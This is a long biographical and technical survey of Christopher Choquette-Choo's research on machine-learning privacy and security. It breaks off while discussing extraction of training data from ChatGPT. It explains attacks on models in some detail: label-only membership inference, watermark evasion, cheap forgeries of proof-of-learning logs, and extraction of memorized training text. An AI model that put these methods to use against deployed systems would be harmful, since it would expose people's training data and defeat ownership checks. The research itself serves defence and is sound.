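# Christopher A. Choquette-Choo: career and research from Toronto to Google DeepMind and OpenAI

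## Education, employers and collaborators

Christopher A. Choquette-Choo is a machine learning researcher who studies what models reveal about their training data and how attackers can manipulate those models. He is a research scientist on the Alignment team at OpenAI. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, listed him in that post as of May 2026 in *Christopher Choquette Choo*. He is one of its mentors. He left Google in 2025 after about five years there, and most of his published work dates from before the move. Many pages that list him at Google DeepMind are out of date, including a Google profile in which he describes himself as a research scientist on its Privacy and Security team.

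### From Toronto to Google

He studied Engineering Science at the University of Toronto from 2015 to 2020, majoring in robotics. He held a scholarship for science and engineering students, which Schulich Leaders dates to 2015 in *Christopher Choquette-Choo*. Most of the dates for these years come from his 2023 curriculum vitae. It also lists his undergraduate thesis, which was on label-only membership inference, a way of working out whether an example was in a model's training data from the model's predicted labels, without its confidence scores.

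Choquette-Choo worked at two companies before he joined a research group. At Intel he worked on bug triage, which means sending each report of a software fault to the engineer who should fix it. This work led to a 2019 paper, and he explains its idea on his website. Picking the right engineer is hard because there are so many, but picking the right team is easier, so a network that also predicts the team can use that information to predict the engineer more accurately.

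His work at Georgian Partners, a Toronto investment firm, was closer to his later research. According to his CV, he worked there on code for TensorFlow Privacy, Google's open-source library for training models with privacy guarantees. Georgian writes in *Why We're Collaborating with Google in TensorFlow Privacy* that it added support for logistic regression and support vector machines, two older and simpler kinds of model, using the Bolt-on method. This was attractive because these models needed only a little random noise to reach a reasonable level of privacy.

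From September 2019 to October 2020 he was a member of the group led by Nicolas Papernot, a professor at the University of Toronto who also holds a chair at the Vector Institute, the city's AI research centre. Schmidt Sciences, in *Nicolas Papernot*, names private learning, proof-of-learning and machine unlearning among the group's projects, and Choquette-Choo worked on all three. The group's page, CleverHans Lab's *Christopher Choquette-Choo*, still describes him as an Engineering Science student and credits him with four papers. One presents a protocol that lets several parties learn from each other's models without exposing their data. The others deal with watermarks that survive model stealing, proving that an owner trained a model, and removing the influence of chosen training data. These four papers and the one from his thesis all appeared in 2021 at leading machine learning and security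 conferences. Six people share equal credit as lead authors of the unlearning paper.

He joined Google in autumn 2020 as an AI Resident, a fixed-term post for people learning to do research. He worked with Wei-Ning Chen and Peter Kairouz on federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without sharing their raw data. They studied how much each device must transmit when encryption and added noise protect its contribution. On one dataset, they reduced this to 1.2 bits per model parameter, with a relative loss in accuracy of under 4%.

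When the residency ended in 2022, he became a research scientist at Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind the following year. He had entered the residency with a bachelor's degree, and his CV lists no doctorate.

According to MATS, Choquette-Choo led privacy and security evaluations for Google's frontier models. In 2024 he wrote on his website that his work had "directly enabled" the release of several of them, naming Gemini, Gemma and PaLM 2, along with the language models in the Gboard phone keyboard. Both claims come from biographical notes, and the technical reports on such models list too many authors to show who led what. His role in one model is clearer. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) lists him as a core contributor to an openly released language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start.

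### The move to OpenAI

The affiliations on his papers suggest that he moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI between May and October 2025. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) still listed him at Google DeepMind in May. He may have left before then, because researchers often keep an old affiliation on work they finished before leaving. In October, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave DeepMind as the place where he had done the work and added the note "Now at OpenAI". *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, lists every author under OpenAI and presents a dataset for training models to obey the more trusted source when instructions conflict.

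Choquette-Choo says on his website that he has written down some thoughts about leaving DeepMind. Several of his colleagues left at around the same time. Nicholas Carlini, a frequent co-author, went to Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) blamed DeepMind's leadership for making security and privacy papers steadily harder to get approved, but he was explaining only his own decision, and Choquette-Choo's reasons should not be guessed from those of his colleagues. By October 2025, Matthew Jagielski was also at Anthropic and Ilia Shumailov was at AI Sequrity, so people who had written attack papers together at Google now worked for several employers, some of them direct competitors.

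### Collaborators

His co-authors fall into three groups that overlap less than one might expect. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, has 29 entries for him from 2021 to 2025 under *Choquette-Choo, Christopher A*. Three are duplicates, which leaves 26 papers. The numbers below count how many of those 26 each person co-wrote with him, on any subject.

| Line of work | Main co-authors, with shared papers |
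|---|---|
| Privacy, unlearning and model ownership (Toronto) | Nicolas Papernot (6) |
| Attacks and memorization | Matthew Jagielski (9), Milad Nasr (8), Katherine Lee (6), Nicholas Carlini (5), Florian Tramèr (5), Daphne Ippolito (3) |
| Private training | Abhradeep Thakurta (7), Arun Ganesh (6), Peter Kairouz (5), Thomas Steinke (4), Brendan McMahan (2) |

The figures in the first two rows are too low because the index leaves out the big security conferences. Several of his papers with Papernot, Carlini, Tramèr and Jagielski appeared there, including those on machine unlearning and data poisoning.

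Choquette-Choo kept working with Papernot long after leaving Toronto, and four of their six papers date from 2023 or later. His work with Carlini and Tramèr goes back at least to the label-only paper, which they co-authored and which grew out of his undergraduate thesis. Thakurta, Ganesh and Steinke share only one paper in the index with Nasr and Jagielski, a study of how much privacy a training run gains if nobody sees the intermediate versions of the model. Kairouz works across the groups more than the others do.

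His place in the author lists also differs. On the attack papers from Google he is usually in the middle, behind Carlini, Nasr or Jagielski. He is first on six of the seven papers with Thakurta, but five of those six list the names alphabetically, so his position on them is weak evidence that he led the work. The label-only paper is better evidence, because he is first and the order is not alphabetical.

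Two of Choquette-Choo's earlier co-authors, Nasr and Nikhil Kandpal, appear again at OpenAI as authors of *IH-Challenge*. Kandpal was first author of a 2023 paper with Choquette-Choo on detecting whether a particular person's writing was used to train a language model.

### Memorization, membership inference and differential privacy

Most of this work is based on three ideas. The first is easier to follow with some background on how a language model produces text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a passage gives the chance that the model will write the whole passage after a given prompt.

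A model memorizes a training example when it stores the example in a form that can later be recovered. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) count a training passage as memorized if the model gives it an unusually high probability. Data extraction, which means getting the model to output the passage, is narrower. When they tested Llama 3.1 70B on books, the probability that a 50-token passage had to exceed to count as memorized was in some cases as low as 10⁻²⁷. A passage could therefore count as memorized even if nobody could sample often enough to see it come out. A common practical test is much stricter. The *VaultGemma* team, for instance, gave the model 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether its next 50 matched the original exactly or to within a 10% edit distance.

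"Unusually high" needs a baseline, because a good model can finish many sentences it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues get one by running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. When the endings were only 10 tokens of Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen text about 24% as often as training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. They also repeated another team's method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but equally well on a remark that a basketball player made long after the model's training had ended.

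Researchers must also decide how close a copy has to be to count. Barbero and colleagues show a multiple-choice maths question, generated by OLMo 2 13B, that is nearly identical to one in its training data except that all four wrong answers are different. A character-by-character comparison scores the pair at 0.70, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9. A comparison of meaning, using numerical representations from a second model, scores it at 0.986. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by characters would miss at least nine tenths of the data they could extract. The baseline matters even more when comparing by meaning, because a model that has learned the pattern of a maths question may write questions very similar to ones it never saw.

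Membership inference is deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether an example the attacker already has was in the model's training data. In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains other models for comparison. In the version that Hayes and colleagues used, the attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of data, so that any given example is in the training set of about half of them. The attacker then records each model's loss on the example, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, and compares the target model's loss with two distributions, one from the models trained on the example and one from the rest, to see which it fits better.

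Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 such models, the largest with a billion parameters. They scored the attack by its chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under ordinary training conditions, it beat guessing but never reached 0.7. They also found no correlation between the examples this attack exposes and those that extraction recovers. A model that resists one attack may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

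Both attacks measure leakage after the fact. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits it in advance. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the distribution of a computation's output only slightly. Let M be a randomised computation, such as a training run with noise in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in that one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

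Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probability of any outcome with the person's data is at most e^ε (epsilon) times its probability without that data, plus a small allowance δ (delta). Because D and D′ can trade places, the same limit holds in the other direction. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε and δ were both zero, the data would make no difference, and the model could learn nothing from anyone.

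*VaultGemma* has an ε of 2.0 and a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance when a given training example is absent has a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million when that example is present. The same bound limits membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether an example was in the training data. If the attacker wrongly says yes for 1% of absent examples, they can correctly say yes for at most about 7.4% of those present, whatever method they use.

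The protection covers only the unit by which D and D′ differ, which can be everything one person contributed or, as in *VaultGemma*, a single training example. If a passage occurs in ten examples, the ε for the whole passage is ten times larger. At an ε of 20, the factor e^ε is about 485 million, and the guarantee no longer rules out anything of practical interest.

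## Unlearning, membership inference and model ownership

### Deleting data from a trained model

Differential privacy keeps each person's influence on a model small but does not remove it. People who ask a company to delete their data, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them do, may want that influence removed completely. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a strict test. After a company unlearns a record it trained on, the distribution of models it could end up with must be identical to the one it would have got by never using the record. Choquette-Choo is third of the eight authors, but the paper lists its six lead authors alphabetically.

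The simplest way to pass the test is to delete the record and retrain from scratch, which is slow and expensive for a large neural network. Shortcuts are hard to find because once a record has changed the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), every later step depends on that change, and nobody knows how to subtract it.

The paper's method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), limits in advance how far a record's influence can spread. A company using it splits its data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between them. To classify a new input, the company runs all the models and takes the majority answer. Deleting a record then affects only the model whose shard held it.

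A company with 100,000 records might split them equally into 20 shards and train a separate model on each. After one deletion, it retrains only the affected model, using the remaining 4,999 records in that shard. It can reduce the work further by cutting each shard into, say, 50 slices of 100 records. It trains each model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving the weights before it adds each new slice. If the deleted record was in slice 40, the company can restart from the weights it saved just before adding that slice. If the record was in the first slice, it still has to retrain that whole model, and on average slicing cuts the work by no more than a third. Together, sharding and slicing would reduce the average computation for a single deletion in this example to about a thirtieth of full retraining.

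The measured gains were smaller because Bourtoule and colleagues processed several deletions at once. They used 20 shards and 50 slices and deleted about 0.003% of each dataset.

| Dataset | Deletions | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet (photos, 100 categories) | 4 | 8.01× | 16.7 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 |
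| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 |
| ImageNet (photos, 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 |

The speed-up shrinks as deletions increase because random deletions land in different shards. Eight deletions hit about 7 of the 20 shards on average, and 39 hit about 17. Beyond three deletions per shard, or 60 in this set-up, the speed-up disappears.

Accuracy falls because each model sees only a twentieth of the data, which is plenty for recognising digits but leaves few examples per category in ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Averaging the models' confidence scores, instead of counting votes, reduced the average top-5 loss on ImageNet from about 16 points to 12. Starting from a model already trained on public images worked better. With ten shards and CIFAR-100,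 a set of small photos in 100 categories, the top-5 loss fell below 1 point and the loss on the single best guess fell to about 4. This helps only as long as nobody needs to delete anything from the public images. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to remove a whole category of data at once.

All these tests used classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of labels. Generative models can produce almost anything, which changes what deleting training data achieves. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removal, which takes the influence of particular training data out of a model, from suppression, which stops certain content from appearing in its outputs. People often confuse the two. Choquette-Choo is listed third and is one of eight authors with first-author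 credit. Papernot is also an author.

One of their examples is Spiderman. A company could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from its training data and train a new model from scratch. The new model might still draw something that looks like Spiderman, because generative models don't only reproduce their training data. Deletion works on items that someone can find in a dataset, not on the general idea of Spiderman or on knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule, which a model may have picked up from patterns across many documents.

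Suppression has the opposite weakness, because a filter can block pictures of Spiderman but leaves the influence of the training data in the weights. It may therefore do nothing for a person who wants their data deleted. Filters also can't account for what people will do with outputs that look harmless.

This criticism does not refute SISA's claim to give the same guarantee as retraining from scratch. But that guarantee is weaker than many people assumed, because it covers only what went into the model. Bogen and colleagues still see limited uses for unlearning, though they doubt it will ever deliver full legal compliance. It is also unsettled whether the GDPR's right to erasure applies to trained models as well as to their training data.

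### Membership inference from labels alone

Most membership inference attacks on classifiers rely on confidence scores. A classifier that labels a photo "cat" also gives a score for each possible label, and its top score tends to be higher for photos from its training data. Several defences therefore hide or distort the scores. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker can infer membership from the predicted labels alone. Choquette-Choo is the first of the paper's four authors.

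Their attack measures how far an attacker can change an input before the model's label changes. Labels for training examples tend to be more stable. For logistic regression, a simple model that separates two classes with a flat boundary, stability and confidence are two versions of the same quantity. The model's confidence in an input x is

σ(w·x + b)

where w and b are numbers learned in training and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The distance from x to the boundary is

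(w·x + b) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every input and σ always rises, ranking inputs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. Choquette-Choo and colleagues could not prove this for deep networks, but they expected something close to it to hold, and their experiments supported them.

To find the distance without seeing scores, the attacker starts from an input that the model labels differently and moves it step by step towards the target, while keeping it just on the far side of the boundary. This takes about 2,500 queries per example, which cost around $0.25 at the time. In cheaper versions, the attacker rotates or shifts an image slightly, or adds random noise, and checks whether the label changes.

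An attacker can also do surprisingly well without any measurements, by guessing that any example the model gets wrong was not in its training data. On CIFAR-100 this crude rule was right 83.5% of the time, because the model did far better on its training data than on new data. The attack using confidence scores reached 88.1%, and the attack using distance to the boundary reached 88.0%. These conditions favour an attacker, because the models had at most 30,000 training examples and fitted them much too closely.

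MemGuard, one of the two defences they broke, alters the scores but leaves the top label as it is. On the shopping records, it cut the confidence attack's accuracy from 86.1% to 50%, which is chance. The label-only attack was right 87.4% of the time with or without MemGuard, because MemGuard doesn't change the labels. MemGuard had looked strong because its designers tested it against attackers who had practised on undefended models. The other defence, adversarial regularization, trains a model against a simulated attacker who reads its scores. It brought the confidence attack to within 3 points of chance, but the label-only attacks did significantly better. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest comparing an attack that uses scores with the crude rule. If the attack does much worse, the defence is probably hiding the leak without stopping it.

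Only differentially private training and strong L2 regularization, which penalises large weights, consistently worked as defences. Both also protected unusual examples, which are easier to identify than typical ones, but they greatly reduced accuracy. When private training matched the accuracy of an undefended model, its ε was above 100, which guarantees practically no privacy. The best compromise was to start from a model trained on non-private data and then train it privately on the sensitive data. Training on shifted copies of each image, a common technique, raised accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7%, but attackers who tried the same shifts became more successful.

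CaPC, the Toronto group's protocol for learning from other parties' models, also uses differential privacy. Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues introduced the protocol in *CaPC Learning* (2021). His name comes first in an author list that begins in alphabetical order. When one party wants a label for an input, the other parties' models vote on it under encryption, and the protocol adds noise to the vote count before revealing the winner (*Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning*, 2022).

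*OSLO* (2024), which presents a rival method, points out that label-only attacks typically need many queries and, when the attacker can tolerate only a few false alarms, identify few members. The second problem is more serious because an attack that is right 88% of the time overall may still raise too many false alarms to establish that any particular person's data was in the training set.

It was also unclear whether membership inference would work on large language models, which are often trained on each text only once and so are less likely to fit it too closely. Some studies had reported high success, but they compared text from before a model's training cut-off with text from after it, so their attacks may only have been distinguishing old text from new. In controlled tests, such attacks often did little better than guessing. But these tests used weak attacks, because strong ones require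 many comparison models and nobody had trained enough of these at a realistic scale.

Hayes and colleagues tested membership inference attacks on language models in 2025, with Choquette-Choo as third of sixteen authors. They trained models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on up to 50 million examples of web text each. Earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000. They settled on 128 reference models for each attack because doubling the number improved the score by only 0.2%.

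Under ordinary training conditions, with one pass through the data and 20 tokens per parameter, the attack did best against a model with 85 million parameters, scoring 0.699, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar scores at every size, but the scores varied irregularly: 0.689 at 302 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at about a billion. They offer possible reasons but no firm explanation.

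Repetition had a clearer effect. A model with 44 million parameters scored 0.620 after one pass through its full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, with the same total amount of training. Examples that came late in training also tended to be more vulnerable.

The attacker in this study knew how the target model was built and could train on data from the same pool. Attackers of commercial models would seldom have either advantage, so the scores are best read as an upper limit for attacks with fewer resources on similar models. They are weaker evidence about today's largest models, which have far more than a billion parameters, especially since the risk did not change steadily with size.

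### Proving who trained a model

In model stealing, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. This is hard to prevent because the attacker's queries can look just like a customer's. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) tried instead to make stolen copies recognisable. Choquette-Choo is the second of the paper's four authors.

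A watermark in this sense is a set of odd answers that only the owner knows about. The owner might add a small white square to pictures of the digit 1 and train the model to label them as 9. If a suspect model makes the same mistake, it is probably a copy. But a thief copying the model has no reason to send it pictures with the white square. After ordinary training, the model also tends to process marked pictures with a few neurons that normal pictures seldom activate, so the copy learns the normal task but not the watermark.

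Jia and colleagues add a second term to the loss that training minimises:

total loss = task loss − κ × entanglement

Entanglement is high when the model represents marked 1s and genuine 9s similarly at each layer. Training increases entanglement because of the minus sign. The owner can raise κ (kappa) to make the mark more durable, but this may reduce accuracy. Because the same neurons handle both kinds of picture, a thief who copies how the model treats genuine 9s also copies the mark.

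Across six combinations of dataset and model, the stolen copies gave the secret answer to 38% of marked inputs on average, against about 6% with an ordinary watermark. The method lowered accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average. A rate of 38% is enough to claim ownership because an unrelated model would give those answers no more often than chance. When the rate is above 23%, the owner can claim ownership with 95% confidence after about 30 queries. The lowest rate, just under 19% on CIFAR-10, required just under 100 queries.

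Thieves who know about the method can weaken or evade the watermark, but most of their options make the copied model less accurate. Removing rarely used neurons pushed the watermark's success rate below 20% only once accuracy had dropped by more than 40 points. Filtering out suspicious queries caught over 90% of marked inputs but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. On a dataset of clothing pictures, the success rate fell from 49% to 6% when thieves knew everything about the watermark except the two classes it linked and guessed those correctly. With ten classes there are 90 possible pairs, and each attempt means training another model. A thief who learns the secret trigger can remove the watermark completely. The method was also less effective on some deeper networks and on tasks with more classes, and Jia and colleagues left scaling it up as an open problem.

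A watermark can show that one model is a copy of another. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for owners to prove that they trained a model. Choquette-Choo is third of the paper's seven authors and one of three joint secondary authors. During training, the owner saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the settings and data used in between, creating a log that a thief with only the final weights would not have. The owner then encrypts, signs and publishes the log. In a dispute, a verifier loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow it and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

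The verifier must allow for some error, because the same steps on the same data give slightly different weights each time on real hardware. The difference is negligible over a single step but accumulates over many. When the team repeated a whole training run on CIFAR-10 with the same starting weights and data order, the new model was about 95% as far from the original as an independently trained one. The verifier therefore replays only short stretches and accepts a result within a fixed distance δ of the logged weights. To save time, it checks only the largest few updates in each pass through the data, where the team expected a forgery to show. They argued that forging a log by working backwards from the final weights would take at least as much computation as honest training.

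Another team soon published forgeries that took less computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including Choquette-Choo as fifth of eight authors, reviewed the dispute in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They agreed that forgery was possible but found problems with the other team's attacks. One attack failed for both teams, and another worked only if the forger could choose how often to save checkpoints, which the verifier decides. Fang, Jia and colleagues then devised two better attacks.

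The first needs almost no computation. The forger draws a straight line from a random starting point to the stolen weights and logs points along it, spaced far less than δ apart. The forger also claims to have trained with a learning rate, which sets the size of each step, close to zero. When the verifier replays a stretch, the weights barely move and so stay within δ of the next logged point. The forgery passes even if the verifier checks every update.

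The other attack exploits the fact that the verifier checks only the largest updates. The forger does a few genuine training steps at a high learning rate, which produces large, valid updates, and fills in the rest of the log with fakes. In tests where the verifier checked five updates per pass, it picked the five genuine ones every time.

Fang and colleagues also found a partial repair, which is to shrink the allowed error along with the size of the update. Tiny fake steps then no longer pass, and in their tests this stopped all the known attacks. They could not prove that it would stop future ones. A forger who has the final weights might be able to find a valid training path to them with less computation than honest training takes. They found no practical way to do this, but ruling it out would require a better theory of how neural networks train. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*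 (2024) still lists a forgery-resistant proof-of-learning as future work.

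## Private training and what language models memorize

Differentially private training usually makes models less accurate, and at Google Choquette-Choo worked on reducing that loss. He also helped measure how much training data language models leak when they are trained without differential privacy.

### Noise that partly cancels

At each step of training, the trainer computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change the model's weights to do better on that example. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the standard method of private training, clips the gradients, shrinking any that exceed a set size, and then adds random noise to their sum. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change that any one example could make to the sum, and without clipping that change would have no limit.

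DP-SGD draws new noise at every step, and the noise accumulates. In the simplest kind of training, the weights after any step are the starting weights minus a constant times the sum of all the gradients so far, so accuracy depends on the error in these running sums. A trainer who records the noise from earlier steps can subtract some of it later.

Matrix factorization is a systematic way of doing this. Let x be the list of summed gradients, one for each step, and let A be the matrix with ones on and below its diagonal and zeros above, so that Ax is the list of running totals. The trainer splits A into two matrices, A = BC, and releases

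B(Cx + z)

where z is a list of independent random draws. Since BC = A, this equals Ax + Bz, which is the true totals plus some noise. C determines how large the draws must be to protect each record, and B determines how much of them ends up in the totals. DP-SGD is the special case in which C leaves x unchanged and B is simply A.

Suppose that training takes four steps and uses each record once, and that the draws z₁ to z₄ each have variance 1. With independent noise, the last running total contains all four draws and has variance 4. Now suppose that the trainer subtracts half of the previous draw at each step. The noise in the last total is then

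z₁ + (z₂ − ½z₁) + (z₃ − ½z₂) + (z₄ − ½z₃) = ½z₁ + ½z₂ + ½z₃ + z₄

and its variance is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75.

This weakens privacy, because the second step now contains information about z₁, which an attacker can use to get a better estimate of the first gradient. The size of this effect depends on the matrix C, which has ones on the diagonal, ½ just below it, then ¼ and ⅛. A record in the first batch therefore affects all four entries of Cx. The squared norm of C's first column is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0156 = 1.328, and the trainer has to multiply the noise variance by this number to restore the original level of privacy.

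| Running total after | Variance with independent noise | Half of previous draw subtracted | The same, rescaled for equal privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.328 |
| Step 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| Step 4 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.32 |

The first total gets slightly worse, but all the others improve. Over a long run, this simple rule would cut the variance of the last total to about a third. A computer can search for matrices that do much better.

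### Results against DP-SGD

Earlier researchers had found the best matrices for a single pass through the data, but most training makes several passes (epochs). Each pass gives an attacker another chance to learn about a record, and calculating the combined effect is intractable in general. In *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022), Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues made the problem manageable by keeping the batches in the same order on every pass, so each record returns after a fixed number of steps.

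On CIFAR-10, their method beat DP-SGD by about 5 percentage points at many privacy levels, though DP-SGD was slightly ahead at an ε of 2. They also trained models to predict the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. At an ε of 8.84, accuracy was 24.94%, compared with 24.11% for the best earlier method. At an ε of 17.7, it was 25.25%, close to the 25.43% they got without privacy protection.

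The comparison gave DP-SGD an advantage. Its privacy calculation normally assumes that the trainer picks each batch at random, which strengthens the privacy guarantee because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record. The team had only shuffled the data, but they calculated DP-SGD's privacy as if they had sampled at random, because earlier studies had done the same. They acknowledge that this is incorrect.

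Their own method couldn't benefit from random sampling, which is most valuable at small ε. *(Amplified) Banded Matrix Factorization* (Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues, 2023) removed this limitation by allowing non-zero entries in C only on the diagonal and a fixed number of bands just below it. With ten bands, a record affects only ten consecutive entries of Cx. If its appearances are at least ten steps apart, their effects don't overlap, and the benefit of sampling applies to each appearance separately.

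They illustrate this with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Over 2,000 steps with batches of 500, DP-SGD gives each image a 1% chance of selection at every step. With ten bands, the trainer splits the images into ten groups of 5,000 and draws each batch from one group, taking the groups in turn. Each image then has a 10% chance of selection, but only at 200 of the steps. Adding bands lets more of the noise cancel but reduces the privacy benefit of sampling. Using one band is the same as DP-SGD, so a trainer who chooses the number of bands well should never do worse than DP-SGD.

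On CIFAR-10, the banded method was about 1 point better than the multi-epoch method for ε between 2 and 5. Below 2, where DP-SGD used to be the best choice, the banded method gained around 3 points, but the advantage disappeared at an ε of about 0.5. Its main drawback is that the trainer must hold noise the size of the whole model in memory for every band, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues say can be prohibitive for models with billions of parameters.

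Later work has mostly supported correlated noise while improving on these matrices. A version for longer training runs, presented in *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024), had lower error than every other method in every setting tested. In *Back to Square Roots* (2025), a newer way of correlating the noise reached 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 9, against 44.6% for DP-SGD. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) reports factorizations that beat the banded method at strong privacy levels when batches are random, though the banded method still had the lowest error without random sampling.

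### Google's phone keyboard

Random sampling is often impossible on phones. Gboard uses federated learning, in which phones send Google model updates and keep the typed text. A phone can take part only when it is charging and on an unmetered connection, so Google can't choose phones at random.

Keeping the text on the phone is not enough to protect it. Suliman and Leith (2022) showed in *Two Models are Better than One* that an attacker could recover the words people typed, and their order, from the training of Gboard's next-word model.

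*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which lists Choquette-Choo fourth of eight authors, reported that Google had trained and launched more than twenty Gboard models with formal privacy guarantees. It also reported that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had such a guarantee by then, and that Google would require one for every future launch. The models are tiny by current standards, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters.

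These models used an older form of correlated noise, which organises the draws in a binary tree. Each round of training combined changes from at least 6,500 phones, and a timer then kept a phone from taking part again for two to six days. Privacy was better for languages with many users, because each phone had to take part less often. The paper gives these levels for the models that re-rank candidate words while someone is typing, with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰:

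| Language | ε |
|---|---|
| Russian | 5.13 |
| French | 7.31 |
| German, British English, Spanish, Italian | 9.01 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 9.56 |

The guarantee covers everything that one device contributes, but the ε values are high. At an ε of 9.01, the factor e^ε is about 8,200. Real leakage may be far smaller than this worst case, though the guarantee alone doesn't establish that.

In live tests, the private next-word models for US English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese were about as accurate as the non-private models they replaced.

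Google adds the noise on its server, so the guarantee protects people from anyone who later examines the model, but not from the server. Two of the models, for US English and Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation, which encrypts the phones' contributions so that the server can recover only their sum.

In the 2023 banded paper, the team also used the banded method to train a Spanish next-word model for Gboard, and compared it with a model trained with the tree method over the same 2,000 rounds. The banded method lowered ε from 6.69 to 4.35, which reduces the worst-case factor from about 800 to about 77. Accuracy rose slightly.

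*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes this as the first successful use of matrix factorization in a federated system. But Google used it less often than the tree method because it needs more memory. Engineers also have to estimate in advance how long training will last and how long each phone will wait between turns, and the method's performance drops quickly if the estimates are wrong. McMahan and colleagues tested a successor that needs memory for about four copies of the model instead of hundreds, and found that it nearly matched the banded method. Choquette-Choo is not an author of that paper.

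### Extracting training data from ChatGPT

Most large language models have no formal privacy guarantee, so researchers have to test their outputs for memorized training data. An earlier attack on GPT-2 confirmed only about 600 memorized examples, because researchers had to check each candidate by hand with a Google search. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) automated the checking. Choquette-Choo is seventh of the paper's ten authors.

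They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output and searched it for stretches of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data. Apart from direct quotations, news articles written after the datasets were collected shared at most 25 consecutive tokens with them, and the team doubled that to 50 to be safe.

For models with public weights but secret training data, the team combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of web text and searched that. The search misses any training text outside this collection, so the table's figures for LLaMA, Mistral and Falcon are lower bounds.

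| Model | Share of output copied | Distinct 50-token stretches |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.122% | 199,520 |

The memorized stretches overlap, so the number of separate passages is much smaller. The count kept rising as the models generated more text, and passed 30 million with 500 times as much output from GPT-Neo 6B. Larger models in the same family generally output more memorized text.

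The team also compared their attack with a test that gives the model the real beginning of a training passage. GPT-Neo 6B completed 5,010 passages in that test. The attack recovered about 36% of them without access to the training data, along with 618 passages that the test missed. Earlier attacks had therefore been more successful than previously realised, because most of what they extracted had not been checked.

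ChatGPT at first seemed much less likely to repeat its training data. When the team used the same kind of prompt on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, only 0.02% of the output matched their web collection, compared with 0.852% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a comparable OpenAI model without the chat format. Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as a helpful assistant, seemed the obvious explanation.

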